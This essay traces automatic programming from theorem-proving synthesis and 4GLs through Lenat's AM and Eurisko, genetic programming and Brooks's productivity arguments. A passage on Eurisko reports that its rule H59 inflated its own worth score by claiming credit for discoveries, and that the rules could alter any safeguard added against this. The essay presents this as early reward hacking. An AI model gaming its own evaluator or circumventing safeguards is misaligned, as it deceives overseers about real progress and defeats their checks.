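Given 17 and 5, the program subtracts 5 three times, reaches 2, and returns a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. Nobody has to debug it, because the proof covers every permitted input. (Not every proof would have worked. One that only showed that the absence of a quotient leads to a contradiction would not have told anybody how to compute it.)

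But the proof doesn't guarantee a fast program. This program needs 333,333 subtractions to divide a million by 3. A different proof first divides n by 2d and then adjusts the answer. The resulting program doubles the divisor each time it calls itself, so it needs only about 20 calls for the same division. Both proofs are correct, and Rich and Waters point out that theorem proving does not favor the one that gives the faster program.

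Finding any proof was also hard. If ten rules apply at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 100 billion billion sequences of twenty. In 1992 no available method could prove theorems complicated enough to yield programs of realistic size. Some systems therefore relied on the user to guide the proof, but people who wanted to avoid programming presumably didn't want to prove theorems either.

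Most researchers worked on a less ambitious approach, in which the system rewrites a very high-level program one piece at a time. For example, if the computer stores a set as a list, a rule might replace an instruction to do something to every member of the set with a loop through the list. Each rule is simple, but somebody still has to advise the system on which rules to apply where.

According to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, Japan's national Fifth Generation project began in 1982 with about ¥57 billion to spend over ten years on machines that would reason in logic and communicate in something close to ordinary language. People now generally regard it as a commercial failure, and ordinary computers overtook its specialised machines within the decade.

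A faster computer or a better theorem prover could relax these limits. Neither would help somebody who had written the wrong specification.

### How specifications go wrong

Even a simple task like sorting names is easy to specify incorrectly. If the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list can easily be proved to meet it, because an empty list is in alphabetical order.

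Requiring every name in the input to appear in the output rules out the empty list. But if the input contains two people called Ann Lee, the output can still list that name once, or five times. So the specification has to require each name to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. Even then, it does not determine whether McAdam should come before Macdonald, as it does in some library catalogues.

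A human programmer would fill most of these gaps without asking, because people know what lists of names are for. A theorem prover can use any of them to produce a program that meets the specification but not the user's intent. Rich and Waters argue that an automatic programming system should try in good faith to satisfy the spirit of a request, and that pure deduction is at odds with this. They compare requirements to legal contracts, which also work only when both sides act in good faith, since either side can always cheat without breaking the letter of the contract.

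Rich and Waters compared ways of describing a program by specifying one small example in several ways. The program reads a string of characters. If the string contains a number in octal (base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7), with or without blanks around it, the program returns the number's value. Otherwise it returns −1. For example, "132" gives 64 + 24 + 2 = 90.

| Description | Length | Drawback |
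|---|---|---|
| English | 2 sentences | Vague about plus and minus signs and about numbers too big for the computer |
| Examples of input and output | 6 examples | Many open questions, such as what to do with letters or longer numbers |
| Diagram | 4 states, joined by arrows | Still silent on numbers that are too big |
| Logic | About 10 lines | Very hard to read |
| Pascal program | 17 lines | Includes all the steps |

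The logical version was precise, but it was not much shorter than the program and was harder to check. Rich and Waters, who presented it, admit that it is "far from obvious" that one of its main formulas describes the value of an octal number. If that formula contained a mistake, even a flawless synthesis system would produce a program with the same mistake.

Small changes can also have consequences that the person asking for them does not foresee. Suppose the user decides to allow a minus sign in front of the number. The input "-1" is now valid, but its value, −1, is also the signal for an invalid input. Rich and Waters imagined a system that would point this out in conversation.

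Some specifications are short because they can leave out everything the customer does not care about. For division, one line defines the correct answer, and the customer does not care how the computer calculates it, so the specification can omit nearly the whole program.

With a cash machine, the customer is indifferent to very little. It is easy to say that somebody inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and an amount, and gets the money. But the bank also needs to decide:

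- what every screen and receipt looks like
- where the correct passwords are, and how to protect them from the bank's own staff
- how quickly the machine has to respond
- what happens if somebody has tampered with the card
- what to do about every possible error by the customer, the machine, the central computer or the telephone line.

Someone at the bank has an opinion on most of these, or will form one after the first complaint. A better notation can help people write such decisions more briefly, but someone still has to make them. Rich and Waters conclude that requirements are at best approximations, and that there is no practical limit to what a complete requirement would have to include.

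### Knowing what people want

Rich and Waters had made many of the same arguments in a 1988 article, which the Texas teaching notes on *Automatic Programming* summarise. They criticised what they called the "cocktail party" version of automatic programming, in which a user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief request and a system that knows only about programming turns it into an efficient program.

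A request can be brief only if whoever receives it knows the subject. When a manager asks for a new accounting system, an accounting expert first works out in detail what the manager needs. A systems analyst, who knows a fair amount about both accounting and software, turns this into a specification. Then a programmer, who also has to know some accounting, writes the code. A tool that replaced all three would need expert knowledge of accounting and every other field its users worked in.

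In 1992 there was "no hint" that artificial intelligence was anywhere near a fully automatic system that anyone could use to write many kinds of program. Every project therefore gave up something. Very high-level languages such as SETL could handle many kinds of program, but only programmers could use them. Report generators were fully automatic and anyone could use them, but they only produced reports. Rich and Waters gave up full automation in their MIT project, the Programmer's Apprentice, an assistant that handled routine details while a person made the larger decisions and checked its work.

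This part of their argument has weakened the most, because language models now combine broad knowledge of other fields with a command of plain English. Their other points do not depend on how much the machine knows. Users often start with only a vague idea of what they want and find out the rest by trying early versions. They also change their minds, or other people change the requirements. New Jersey's legislature, for example, required the motor vehicle division to start issuing boat titles in 1985, when the contract for the system was already running. No specification from 1983 could have included that requirement, so the division had to order an addition. It was one of many, and the committee's chairman put the total for extras at around $700,000.

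The programmer also has to advise the user about the requirements. Loosening a requirement slightly may allow a much faster program, but a user who never talks to the programmer won't find that out. Rich and Waters therefore expected programming to remain a dialogue, with as much work going into changing requirements as into meeting them.

Robert Balzer came to a similar view after nearly 15 years of work on automatic programming. *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1985) describes an automatic compiler as only one part of what the field needs. The field also needs ways to get the specification from people, check that it is the one they intended, and interactively translate it into something a compiler can handle. A better code generator does not supply the first two, which concern people's intentions.

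### What survived

Many tools from this period were very successful. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* lists SQL, spreadsheets and report builders as results of the 4GL wave. Screen painters also worked well. A user draws a data-entry form, and the tool writes the code that displays it and connects it to a database. Each of these tools handles a narrow kind of task, so its designers could build in knowledge that a general system would have lacked. Users can also inspect the output easily, which helps them notice when they have asked for the wrong thing.

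Spreadsheets are the best example of how the prediction about programmers went wrong. Millions of people now use them without hiring a programmer or learning to program. But anyone who maintains a complicated spreadsheet for years has to track down errors, adapt it to new needs and avoid breaking what already works, which is much like maintaining a program. Rich and Waters expected end users to become programmers in this sense, and professionals to use better tools to attempt "enormous" systems instead of "merely huge" ones.

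Later employment figures fit this reasonably well. In 2000 the United States had about 700,000 computer programmers, who in the official statistics write code to somebody else's design, and about as many software developers, who also work out what to build. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers, according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*. Some people may only have changed job titles, but that cannot explain why the total for the two groups rose by about half.

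This kind of success did not help people build better tools. A compiler can compile its own source code, but a report generator only produces reports, so it can't be used to write another report generator. People had to extend these tools by hand. Rich and Waters observed that the first few features were easy to add, but each one made the tool harder to modify, until returns diminished rapidly.

Balzer's group came closer to a loop, because it used its own system to build prototypes for its research and planned to release the system to other researchers. But people still had to supply the knowledge. The Texas notes quote Rich and Waters' conclusion that nearly all the benefits of automatic programming come from reusing knowledge that a system already contains. To get more out of such a system, people first had to add knowledge to it, just as they had to add subroutines to Hopper's library.

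## Why did Eurisko and genetic programming level off?

Eurisko and genetic programming were meant to find new knowledge that people would otherwise have to add by hand. They came closer to a self-improvement loop than the other early waves, and both had striking successes before progress slowed.

### AM and its fixed rules

Before writing Eurisko, Douglas Lenat built AM, the Automated Mathematician, as his 1976 doctoral project at Stanford. AM proposed mathematical ideas but could not prove them. It began with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb (Lenat, 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). Each concept was a record with slots for its definition, examples, worth and other properties. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on the one with the best reasons.

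This is roughly how it got from sets to prime numbers:

1. AM tested random pairs of objects to find examples of equal sets, and found very few.
2. One rule was to generalise any concept with few examples. A looser version of "equal" was "has the same length as", which led to the counting numbers.
3. Operations on sets then gave it addition and multiplication.
4. Another rule was to study the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication is finding a number's divisors.
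5. A third rule was to look at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, one with a single divisor (the number 1), and 24 with exactly two. The person watching renamed this last group "primes".

AM then conjectured that every number has only one factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In a couple of hours it defined about 300 concepts, roughly half of which were already well known to mathematicians.

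According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the share of AM's concepts that were good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent after the first 200 discoveries. AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Its rules were about sets and gave little guidance about numbers. When Lenat added some new rules by hand, the share rose slightly.

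Adding knowledge by hand was also faster. Lenat thought a person could teach AM a concept in a couple of hours, while AM would probably need much longer to master it alone. But like the other tools, AM then needed a person to do the work each time. AM could invent new concepts but not new rules for exploring them, so Lenat decided to let the program work on its rules too.

### Rules that rewrite rules

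In Eurisko, a rule was the same kind of record as a mathematical concept, so any rule that could modify concepts could also modify rules, including rules about how to modify rules. Lenat expected the general knowledge already in AM to be enough for this, but getting good results took about six years.

Lenat's *EURISKO* gives an example of the process. A rule called H12 had often succeeded, and another rule suggested generalising anything that often succeeded. Eurisko replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR so that H12 would apply more often. The new version's conditions were met more often, but it wasn't relevant any more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. After a trial, it permanently kept that rule and a variant of another.

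On a very small scale, this is what Yampolskiy later called "strong" self-improvement, because the program became a little better at improving its rules.

Eurisko also modified parts of its own code. Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, has two tests for equality. EQUAL checks whether two lists have the same contents, while the faster EQ checks whether they are the same list in memory. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and tried replacing EQUAL with EQ. This occasionally made the program faster, but most of the replacements were bugs, since two separate lists can have the same contents. Lenat had also stored Eurisko's main control procedure in a form that the program could rewrite, but every attempt to rewrite it produced bugs.

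In 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, Eurisko evaluated about a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. They included 11 valuable new rules, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already explored these subjects too thoroughly, or that he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

### The Traveller tournaments

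Eurisko did much better at Traveller, a war game set in space. In the game's tournament, each player had an imaginary trillion credits to spend on a fleet. Players chose about 50 features for each ship, such as its armour, engines and weapons, with around ten options for each feature. That allows roughly 10⁵⁰ ship designs, and a fleet could include up to 100 different designs.

Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, compared the winners with the losers and turned the differences into design rules. At first it changed the designs at random. Once it found patterns, such as that more armour and smaller ships helped, it used them to choose which changes to try. According to Johnson, it ran about 10,000 simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each.

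Most entrants brought about 20 large ships to the 1981 tournament, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that this kind of fleet was best. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. After four more exchanges, the opponent had no ships left. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

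The organisers then changed the rules to remove the oddities that Eurisko had exploited. Johnson reports that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. Many of Eurisko's designs were now useless, but some of its general design rules still worked, such as choosing a nearly extreme value for each feature. It won again with fast ships that had no armour. The organisers told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stopped competing.

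Lenat helped Eurisko achieve these wins. He entered 146 concepts about the game by hand and gave Eurisko a good fleet to start from. After about every 12 hours of computing, he read through the results, deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. In the 1981 final, he explained to his opponent how Eurisko's side could withdraw and repair its ships indefinitely if it was losing, and the opponent surrendered without fighting. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. He does not report a run without his regular reviews, so the split is only his impression.

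The game also suited Eurisko unusually well, because Eurisko could use the rulebook to simulate any battle and get a definite result. Any design that won under the rules counted, even if it would be silly in a real navy. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

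Lenat admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes and had little to teach real naval designers. He concluded from this and other projects that a discovery program can't go beyond the knowledge in its simulator. If the simulator follows Newton's physics, the program may rediscover Newton's laws, but it will not find Einstein's.

### The rule that took the credit

Eurisko scored its own rules for "worth" on a scale up to 1,000. One of the first rules it wrote, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made H59 so useful. Whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

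This was hard to prevent because the rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally moved a small part of the code out of their reach. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, treats H59 as an early case of what researchers now call reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

H59 matters for feedback loops because the worth scores were Eurisko's evaluator. Eurisko used them to choose which rules to apply and which to try to build on. If a rule can raise its own score directly, the program can appear to improve quickly while discovering nothing. To keep the scores meaningful, Lenat had to make Eurisko less able to modify itself.

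A second bug was less troublesome. Eurisko once produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted, but that rule was one of the first it deleted.

### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat's thesis blamed AM's decline on its fixed set of rules. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) instead attributed the decline to the way AM represented its ideas.

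Lenat explained this in a 1983 paper. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a "set of sets" had two lines, one checking that the thing was a set and the other checking that all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both lines, it got a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Many mathematical ideas are short in Lisp, so a small change to one often produced another. This required very little understanding of mathematics, and Lenat came to see AM's success as something of a fluke.

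But AM built new concepts out of old ones, so the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. A small change to code that long usually produces nonsense, so AM's early discoveries made later ones harder.

The rules were even harder to modify usefully. At first each one had a large block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, many of them more than a page long. When Lenat let the rules modify each other, the results were terrible. He gradually divided the blocks into dozens of specialised slots, including one for printing, since many rules ended by printing something. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful rules again.

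The representation had to be redesigned repeatedly as Eurisko moved into new subjects and its rules outgrew the existing slots. Eurisko did some of this itself, creating about one new kind of slot for every seven rules it found. Lenat still did much of the redesign, and he considered a suitable representation even more necessary than new rules.

Lenat also thought that good ideas had to be common enough to find. When Eurisko designed three-dimensional computer chips, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. He wrote that if the rate had been one in a billion, the task would not have suited the computers of the 1980s.

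Other researchers were not sure that Lenat had found the right explanation. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, pointed out that Lenat had by then offered three. The latest, from a paper with Edward Feigenbaum, was that AM and Eurisko lacked the vast common knowledge that people share. Nobody had properly tested any of the three explanations. Dietterich suspected that interesting ideas were so dense in elementary mathematics that almost any search would find them. In support, he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose program used brute force to rediscover many of AM's concepts, from addition to logarithms, without modifying the code that represented them.

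One of Lenat's experiments suggests that the rules helped. When AM alternated between its best task and a random one, it took about twice as long, so the random tasks seem to have contributed very little. But Dietterich expected brute force to be slower, though not hopelessly slow, so the result doesn't rule out his view.

Outsiders could not easily check AM or Eurisko. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat kept Eurisko's code largely to himself, and the code of both programs turned up decades later in public archives.

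Ken Haase of MIT partly rebuilt the two programs and found another problem. He argues in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts as material for the next round. AM's most important step, from sets to numbers, failed this test. A procedure called CANONIZE replaced every member of a list with the same symbol, T, so every list of three things became T, T, T, which was AM's version of the number three. CANONIZE worked by recognising certain simple changes to the structure of a list, such as a different order. Its output no longer had any structure of that kind, so AM could use the procedure only once.

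Haase's explanation is compatible with Lenat's. In both, the program used its own output as input, as a feedback loop requires, but that output was worse material than the concepts Lenat had supplied at the start.

### Breeding programs

Eurisko at first changed its fleet designs at random, but soon added rules to guide the changes. Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza did most to develop from the late 1980s, mostly works without such rules. It needs a set of building blocks, an evaluator and a lot of computing power.

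1. Generate a *population* of random programs from the building blocks.
2. Run every program and have the evaluator score it.
3. *Select* parents, with a preference for high scores. A common way is to pick a few programs at random and keep the best two.
4. Combine the parents by *crossover*, which replaces a piece of one program with a piece of the other.
5. *Mutate* some of the offspring by changing a piece at random.
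6. Repeat from step 2 with the new population until a program is good enough or time runs out.

Suppose the goal is a formula that gives 1, 2, 5 and 10 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The building blocks are x, whole numbers, and the signs +, − and ×. The population has four programs, and the evaluator scores each one by adding up how far its answers are from the right ones, so a lower score is better.

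| Program | Answers | Total error | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 2 of 4 |
| x × x | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 4 | 0 of 4 |
| x − 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 0 of 4 |

The first two programs have the lowest errors, so they become parents. Crossover replaces the x in x + 1 with x × x, giving (x × x) + 1, which has no error. The algorithm found this program without using algebra. It combined two useful pieces by chance, and the evaluator measured the result's error.

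A real run is much less tidy. Buontempo used genetic programming for FizzBuzz, a common interview exercise in which a program lists the numbers from 1 to 100 but replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The run had a population of 4,000 programs and lasted 75 generations, which makes about 300,000 candidates. The evaluator ran each new candidate on 101 numbers. The run produced a correct program after several minutes.

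Writing the program by hand would have been much quicker. The search also never found the numbers 3, 5 and 15, so Buontempo had to include ready-made tests for divisibility by each in the building blocks, and those tests are most of the solution.

### What the evaluator cannot see

Genetic programming relies on scores to identify which programs are worth developing, and scores often do this badly. In the small example, x × x is one step away from the correct program. If the evaluator had counted only exactly right answers, x × x would have scored zero, the same as the useless program that always answers 3.

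FizzBuzz has the same problem. Buontempo's evaluator used eight tests, such as "every third result contains Fizz" and "the position of every Buzz is divisible by 5". Taken literally, they give these scores:

| Program | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Returns every number unchanged | 5 of 8 |
| Handles "Fizz" but ignores "Buzz" | 6 of 8 |
| Handles both, but prints "Fizz" for multiples of 15 | 6 of 8 |
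| Correct | 8 of 8 |

The first program does nothing yet passes five tests, partly because it never prints "Buzz" in the wrong place. The third program is nearly finished, but its progress on "Buzz" doesn't raise its score, so selection doesn't favor it over the second, even though a person reading both would see the difference immediately.

One partial remedy is *lexicase selection*, which Lee Spector and colleagues developed. The algorithm chooses each parent by going through the tests in random order and keeping only the programs that do best on each. A program that passes an unusually hard test can therefore be chosen even if its total is low. This would not help choose between the two middle programs here, because they pass the same six tests.

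A second problem is that programs grow without improving, which researchers call *bloat*. Buontempo's successful program had 81 parts, but a program made from the same building blocks can do the job with 13. One piece of the longer program amounts to "if FizzBuzz or FizzBuzz, then FizzBuzz". Other pieces choose between two values on a condition that is always true, so the second value is never chosen.

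Useless code can be an advantage in genetic programming. Most random changes to a working program break it. If half of a program has no effect, about half of the changes do no harm, so its offspring are more likely to survive. But larger programs take longer to run and score. Limits on size help, but they can rule out the solution.

The results also seldom help with the next problem. A new run normally starts with a new random population. When Buontempo switched to the task of telling odd numbers from even ones, a person had to choose different building blocks for the search. Koza devised a way for evolving programs to create their own subroutines, so they could reuse a good piece several times within a run. But as with Hopper's library, a piece that is useful for one problem often doesn't help with another. Eurisko did somewhat better, since a few of its rules carried over from the 1981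 tournament to the 1982 one.

### Patents and computing power

Despite these limits, genetic programming produced some impressive inventions. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010), Koza counted at least 76 results that matched or beat human work, including electrical circuits, antennas and lens systems. Under his fixed criteria, a result could qualify by, for instance, duplicating a patented invention or winning a regulated competition against people. Eurisko's tournament wins would presumably have qualified too.

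Koza attributed much of genetic programming's progress to growing computing power. *Genetic Programming IV* (2003), which he wrote with several colleagues, follows the group's work through five roughly tenfold increases in computer time, or about 100,000-fold in total. Each increase brought more substantial results, from toy problems to patented inventions.

That is good evidence that the method could make use of faster computers, but poor evidence for a feedback loop, because the extra computing power came from outside. Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration depends on what would happen without that outside power. An evolved antenna also does not make the next run of genetic programming faster.

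Most of the 76 results were also specialised designs or formulas, not general software. Automatic programming had always been one of genetic programming's stated goals, but O'Neill and Spector, who work in the field, argued in *Automatic programming: The open issue?* (2020) that most of the field's effort and success had gone elsewhere. They urged their colleagues to return to it.

### Evolving the method of evolution

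If evolution can improve programs, it might also improve the way programs evolve. In his 1987 thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to itself, with one level of evolution improving the crossover and mutation methods used by the level below.

Lenat had already tried something similar with Eurisko, in a simulation of competing animals. The animals hardly improved when mutations were random. Eurisko then looked for changes that tended to occur together in successful offspring. For example, animals that became worse at fighting did better if they also became more sensitive to nearby predators. Eurisko turned these patterns into rules for choosing later mutations, and the animals then improved rapidly. So better methods of variation can make a large difference, at least where the simulation contains such patterns.

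Spector and colleagues later worked on *autoconstructive evolution*, in which each program contains the code that produces its own offspring. A program can then pass on a better way of making changes as well as a better solution. In *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (2016), they acknowledged that earlier such systems had not solved hard problems. Their new system solved a benchmark programming exercise that they considered hard. This showed that the idea could work, but ordinary genetic programming could also solve the exercise.

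One obstacle is the computing time that evaluation requires. A computer can score a program by running it, but to score a method of producing programs, it has to use the method to produce many programs and run them all. If one evolutionary run takes 300,000 candidates, running each of 100 methods once takes 30 million, and one run per method would not be enough to separate good methods from lucky ones.

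Lenat found that testing a rule in Eurisko took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to use the rule to create and test a dozen concepts before the rule's value was clear. A rule for finding rules is another level up, so the improvements that would help a loop to compound take the most effort to recognise.

### The same exercises, with language models

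In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Spector published a standard set of 29 program synthesis exercises, now known as PSB1. They took the exercises from introductory programming courses, so a typical solution is a short program that a beginner could write. Progress on PSB1 was good enough that in 2021 Helmuth and Peter Kelly published PSB2, a harder set of 25 that includes FizzBuzz. PushGP, a leading form of genetic programming, did noticeably worse on PSB2 than on PSB1.

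By then language models could attempt the same exercises. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2022) compared published results for genetic programming with those of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. The two performed about equally well on the benchmarks. But genetic programming usually needed many worked examples and a long time to find a solution, and its programs were often bloated and hard to understand. The researchers did not consider it ready for practical software development, whereas programmers were already using Copilot.

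Copilot started with more information than genetic programming did. It got a description in English, and its model had learned from a huge amount of human-written code, very likely including solutions to some of these exercises. Genetic programming started from random programs and learned only from the tests. This also explains much of the difference in speed, because a model that has learned what working programs look like does not have to search through hundreds of thousands of broken ones.

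Language models had trouble with near misses too. *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (Liventsev et al., 2023) found that Codex often wrote programs that were almost right but failed the tests because of a small mistake, such as the wrong output format. Codex did better than genetic programming on PSB2 when it wrote a draft, ran it, and then repaired or replaced it according to the tests it failed. A language model can read the program and a failed test together and work out what to change, which random mutation cannot do. Later systems such as AlphaEvolve combine the two approaches by having a language model propose the mutations, though they still need an evaluator to choose between the results.

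## Why did faster coding not speed up everything else?

Compilers, fourth-generation languages and genetic programming each automated part of making software and left the rest to people. The whole job takes at least as long as the part people still do, however fast the tool is. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, based one of the best-known forecasts in software engineering on this limit.

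### Essence and accident

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, predicted that no single development in technology or management would make software work ten times as productive within a decade. He divided the difficulties of the work into *essential* ones, which belong to the problem itself, and *accidental* ones, which come from the tools. (The word follows Aristotle, and Brooks later had to explain that he didn't mean "by chance".)

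Suppose a company needs a payroll program. If an employee gets a raise mid-month, somebody has to decide whether to pay that month's overtime at the old rate or the new one. That difficulty is essential, because a programmer needs the answer to write a correct program in any language. Writing the rule in machine code and finding free memory for the result are accidental difficulties, which a compiler removes.

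Brooks thought the essential part would stay hard for four reasons. Programmers turn repeated pieces into subroutines, so a longer program consists mostly of new parts, which can all affect each other. Programs have to fit rules and systems that other people designed, often arbitrarily. Users keep asking for changes. And no single drawing can show a whole program the way a floor plan shows a building.

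The earlier breakthroughs all removed accidental difficulties, and each had a natural limit. Most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but most of that came from the first step up from machine code. Time-sharing cut the wait for results by letting programmers get answers from a computer while they worked. Once the wait falls below about a tenth of a second, people stop noticing it, so shortening it further brings no benefit.

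The forecast also rests on simple arithmetic. If accidental work takes up half of all effort, a tool that eliminates it doubles productivity. For a tenfold gain, accidental work has to make up at least nine tenths of the total. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* (Brooks, 1995), Brooks put the share at "about half or less", stressing that this was only his opinion and that someone could in principle measure it. None of his critics had claimed it was as high as nine tenths.

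### When coding takes no time

Brooks's rule is a special case of *Amdahl's law*, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a tool makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The first term in the brackets is the time for the work that the tool doesn't affect, and the second is the new time for the work that it speeds up.

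*The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) gives a rule of thumb for scheduling software projects, with a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing the components, and a quarter for testing the complete system. Coding therefore takes two months of a 12-month project. If a tool did the coding instantly, the project would still take ten months, making it only 1.2 times as fast.

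The speedup is much larger when the tool can do other stages too. If testing also took no time, only the four months of planning would be left, and the project would go three times as fast.

| Share of the work that the tool speeds up | Overall gain if that work goes 10 times faster | Overall gain if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth (coding) | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Half | 1.8 times | 2 times |
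| Two thirds (coding and testing) | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

Successive compilers saved less and less time because they all sped up the same part of the job. Automating additional stages brings larger and larger speedups, because each stage makes up a larger share of the time that is left. Raising the automated share of the work from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the maximum speedup. The small benefit from coding that takes no time is therefore poor evidence about a tool that does nearly everything. Even with such a tool, the remaining work would limit progress. If 95 per cent of the work goes ten times faster, the other 5 per cent takes up about a third of the new schedule. Code review became the new limit at Anthropic in a similar way.

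One sixth may not be the right share for coding today. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 review of studies in which coding took between 9 and 61 per cent of developers' time. If coding took no time at all, the whole job would go 1.1 times as fast at the low end and 2.6 times as fast at the high end. Brooks's schedule also leaves out research into new techniques, so coding would presumably be a smaller share of a project that included such research.

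Managers can't fully escape the limit by moving idle programmers to the slow stages, because newcomers need training from people who already know the project, and everyone has to coordinate with everyone else. The number of pairs who must coordinate rises from 3 among three people to 45 among ten. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's law, which Brooks admitted was "oversimplifying outrageously": adding people to a late software project makes it later.

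Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one stage leaves the others unchanged, but faster coding can also save some planning time. Like Rich and Waters, Brooks thought that clients find out what they want by trying early versions, so he recommended building quick prototypes. If a prototype takes almost no effort to build, a team can make five and let the client choose, which may take less time than arguing about a written specification.

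### How the forecast held up

Brooks's prediction held for the decade. Reliable figures were still scarce in 1995, but the estimates he collected were all below tenfold. Capers Jones compared two equivalent COBOL programs written ten years apart, the later one with more disciplined methods, and put the gain at threefold. Ed Yourdon saw people getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools. Tom DeMarco had not seen any organisation reach tenfold, even with every new technique combined. Brooks had expected the combined techniques to achieve that, and conceded that this looked too optimistic.

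Many readers had nevertheless found the paper too gloomy. The computer scientist David Harel objected that Brooks judged each technique separately and looked only ten years ahead. Harel also imagined the same paper appearing in 1952, when, he said, programmers struggled with small programs. Better methods made that work ten times easier over the next 25 years, so the paper's pessimism would have looked foolish. Brooks replied that nobody could have written the paper in 1952, because accidental difficulties dominated then. He added that not all programs were small, since about eight programmers had written a complex one to process the 1950 census.

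This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but the forecast still depends heavily on its date. The accidental share of the work was very large in 1952 and perhaps half in 1995, so anyone applying Brooks's argument to a new tool has to estimate it again.

Brad Cox, another critic, thought that programmers could attack the essential difficulties by assembling programs from interchangeable components. He says in a note on a scanned copy of Brooks's paper that he wrote a book and founded a company because he disagreed with the paper's main conclusion. Brooks was also enthusiastic about components, since a team that uses one never has to think about what is inside it. He denied saying that the essential difficulties were hopeless.

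Later measurements also show steady progress and no tenfold jump. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) divided the real output of the US software industry by the number of developers and found that output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 60 years. Reaching it in a decade would require growth of about 26 per cent a year. The rate rose to 6.0 per cent from 2022 to 2025, but Bessen calls this only suggestive because the period is so short.

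*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports a broader measure, total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Between 1987 and 2017, it grew by 1.8 per cent a year in the industry group that contains software publishing and by 12.8 per cent a year in computers and electronics. Over the 30 years, it increased by a factor of 1.7 in the software group and about 47 in computers. Brooks had warned against expecting software to keep up with hardware, whose progress he considered the anomaly.

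Both measures are inexact because statisticians must decide how much of a change in software spending reflects better software and how much reflects higher prices. But only an enormous error could hide a tenfold gain in ten years.

### Does the argument apply to AI?

Brooks did not expect artificial intelligence to be an exception. In 1986, AI included speech recognition and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human experts. He thought better speech recognition would hardly help, because "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it".

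His arithmetic limits tools that only help people express a decision, not tools that help make it. An "essential" difficulty remains whatever tool is used, but a machine may still be able to deal with it. A language model does essential work when it finds the gap in the overtime rule, raises it with the payroll manager and tries out two designs.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, still think something like Brooks's argument holds. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI has shortened the execution step, but people still decide what to build and are accountable for what they deliver, and both require a deep understanding of the code and the business. They argue that better models alone won't change this. Once a company can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the valuable decisions become the ones that people still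 make. Societies can also choose to keep people accountable through law and policy.

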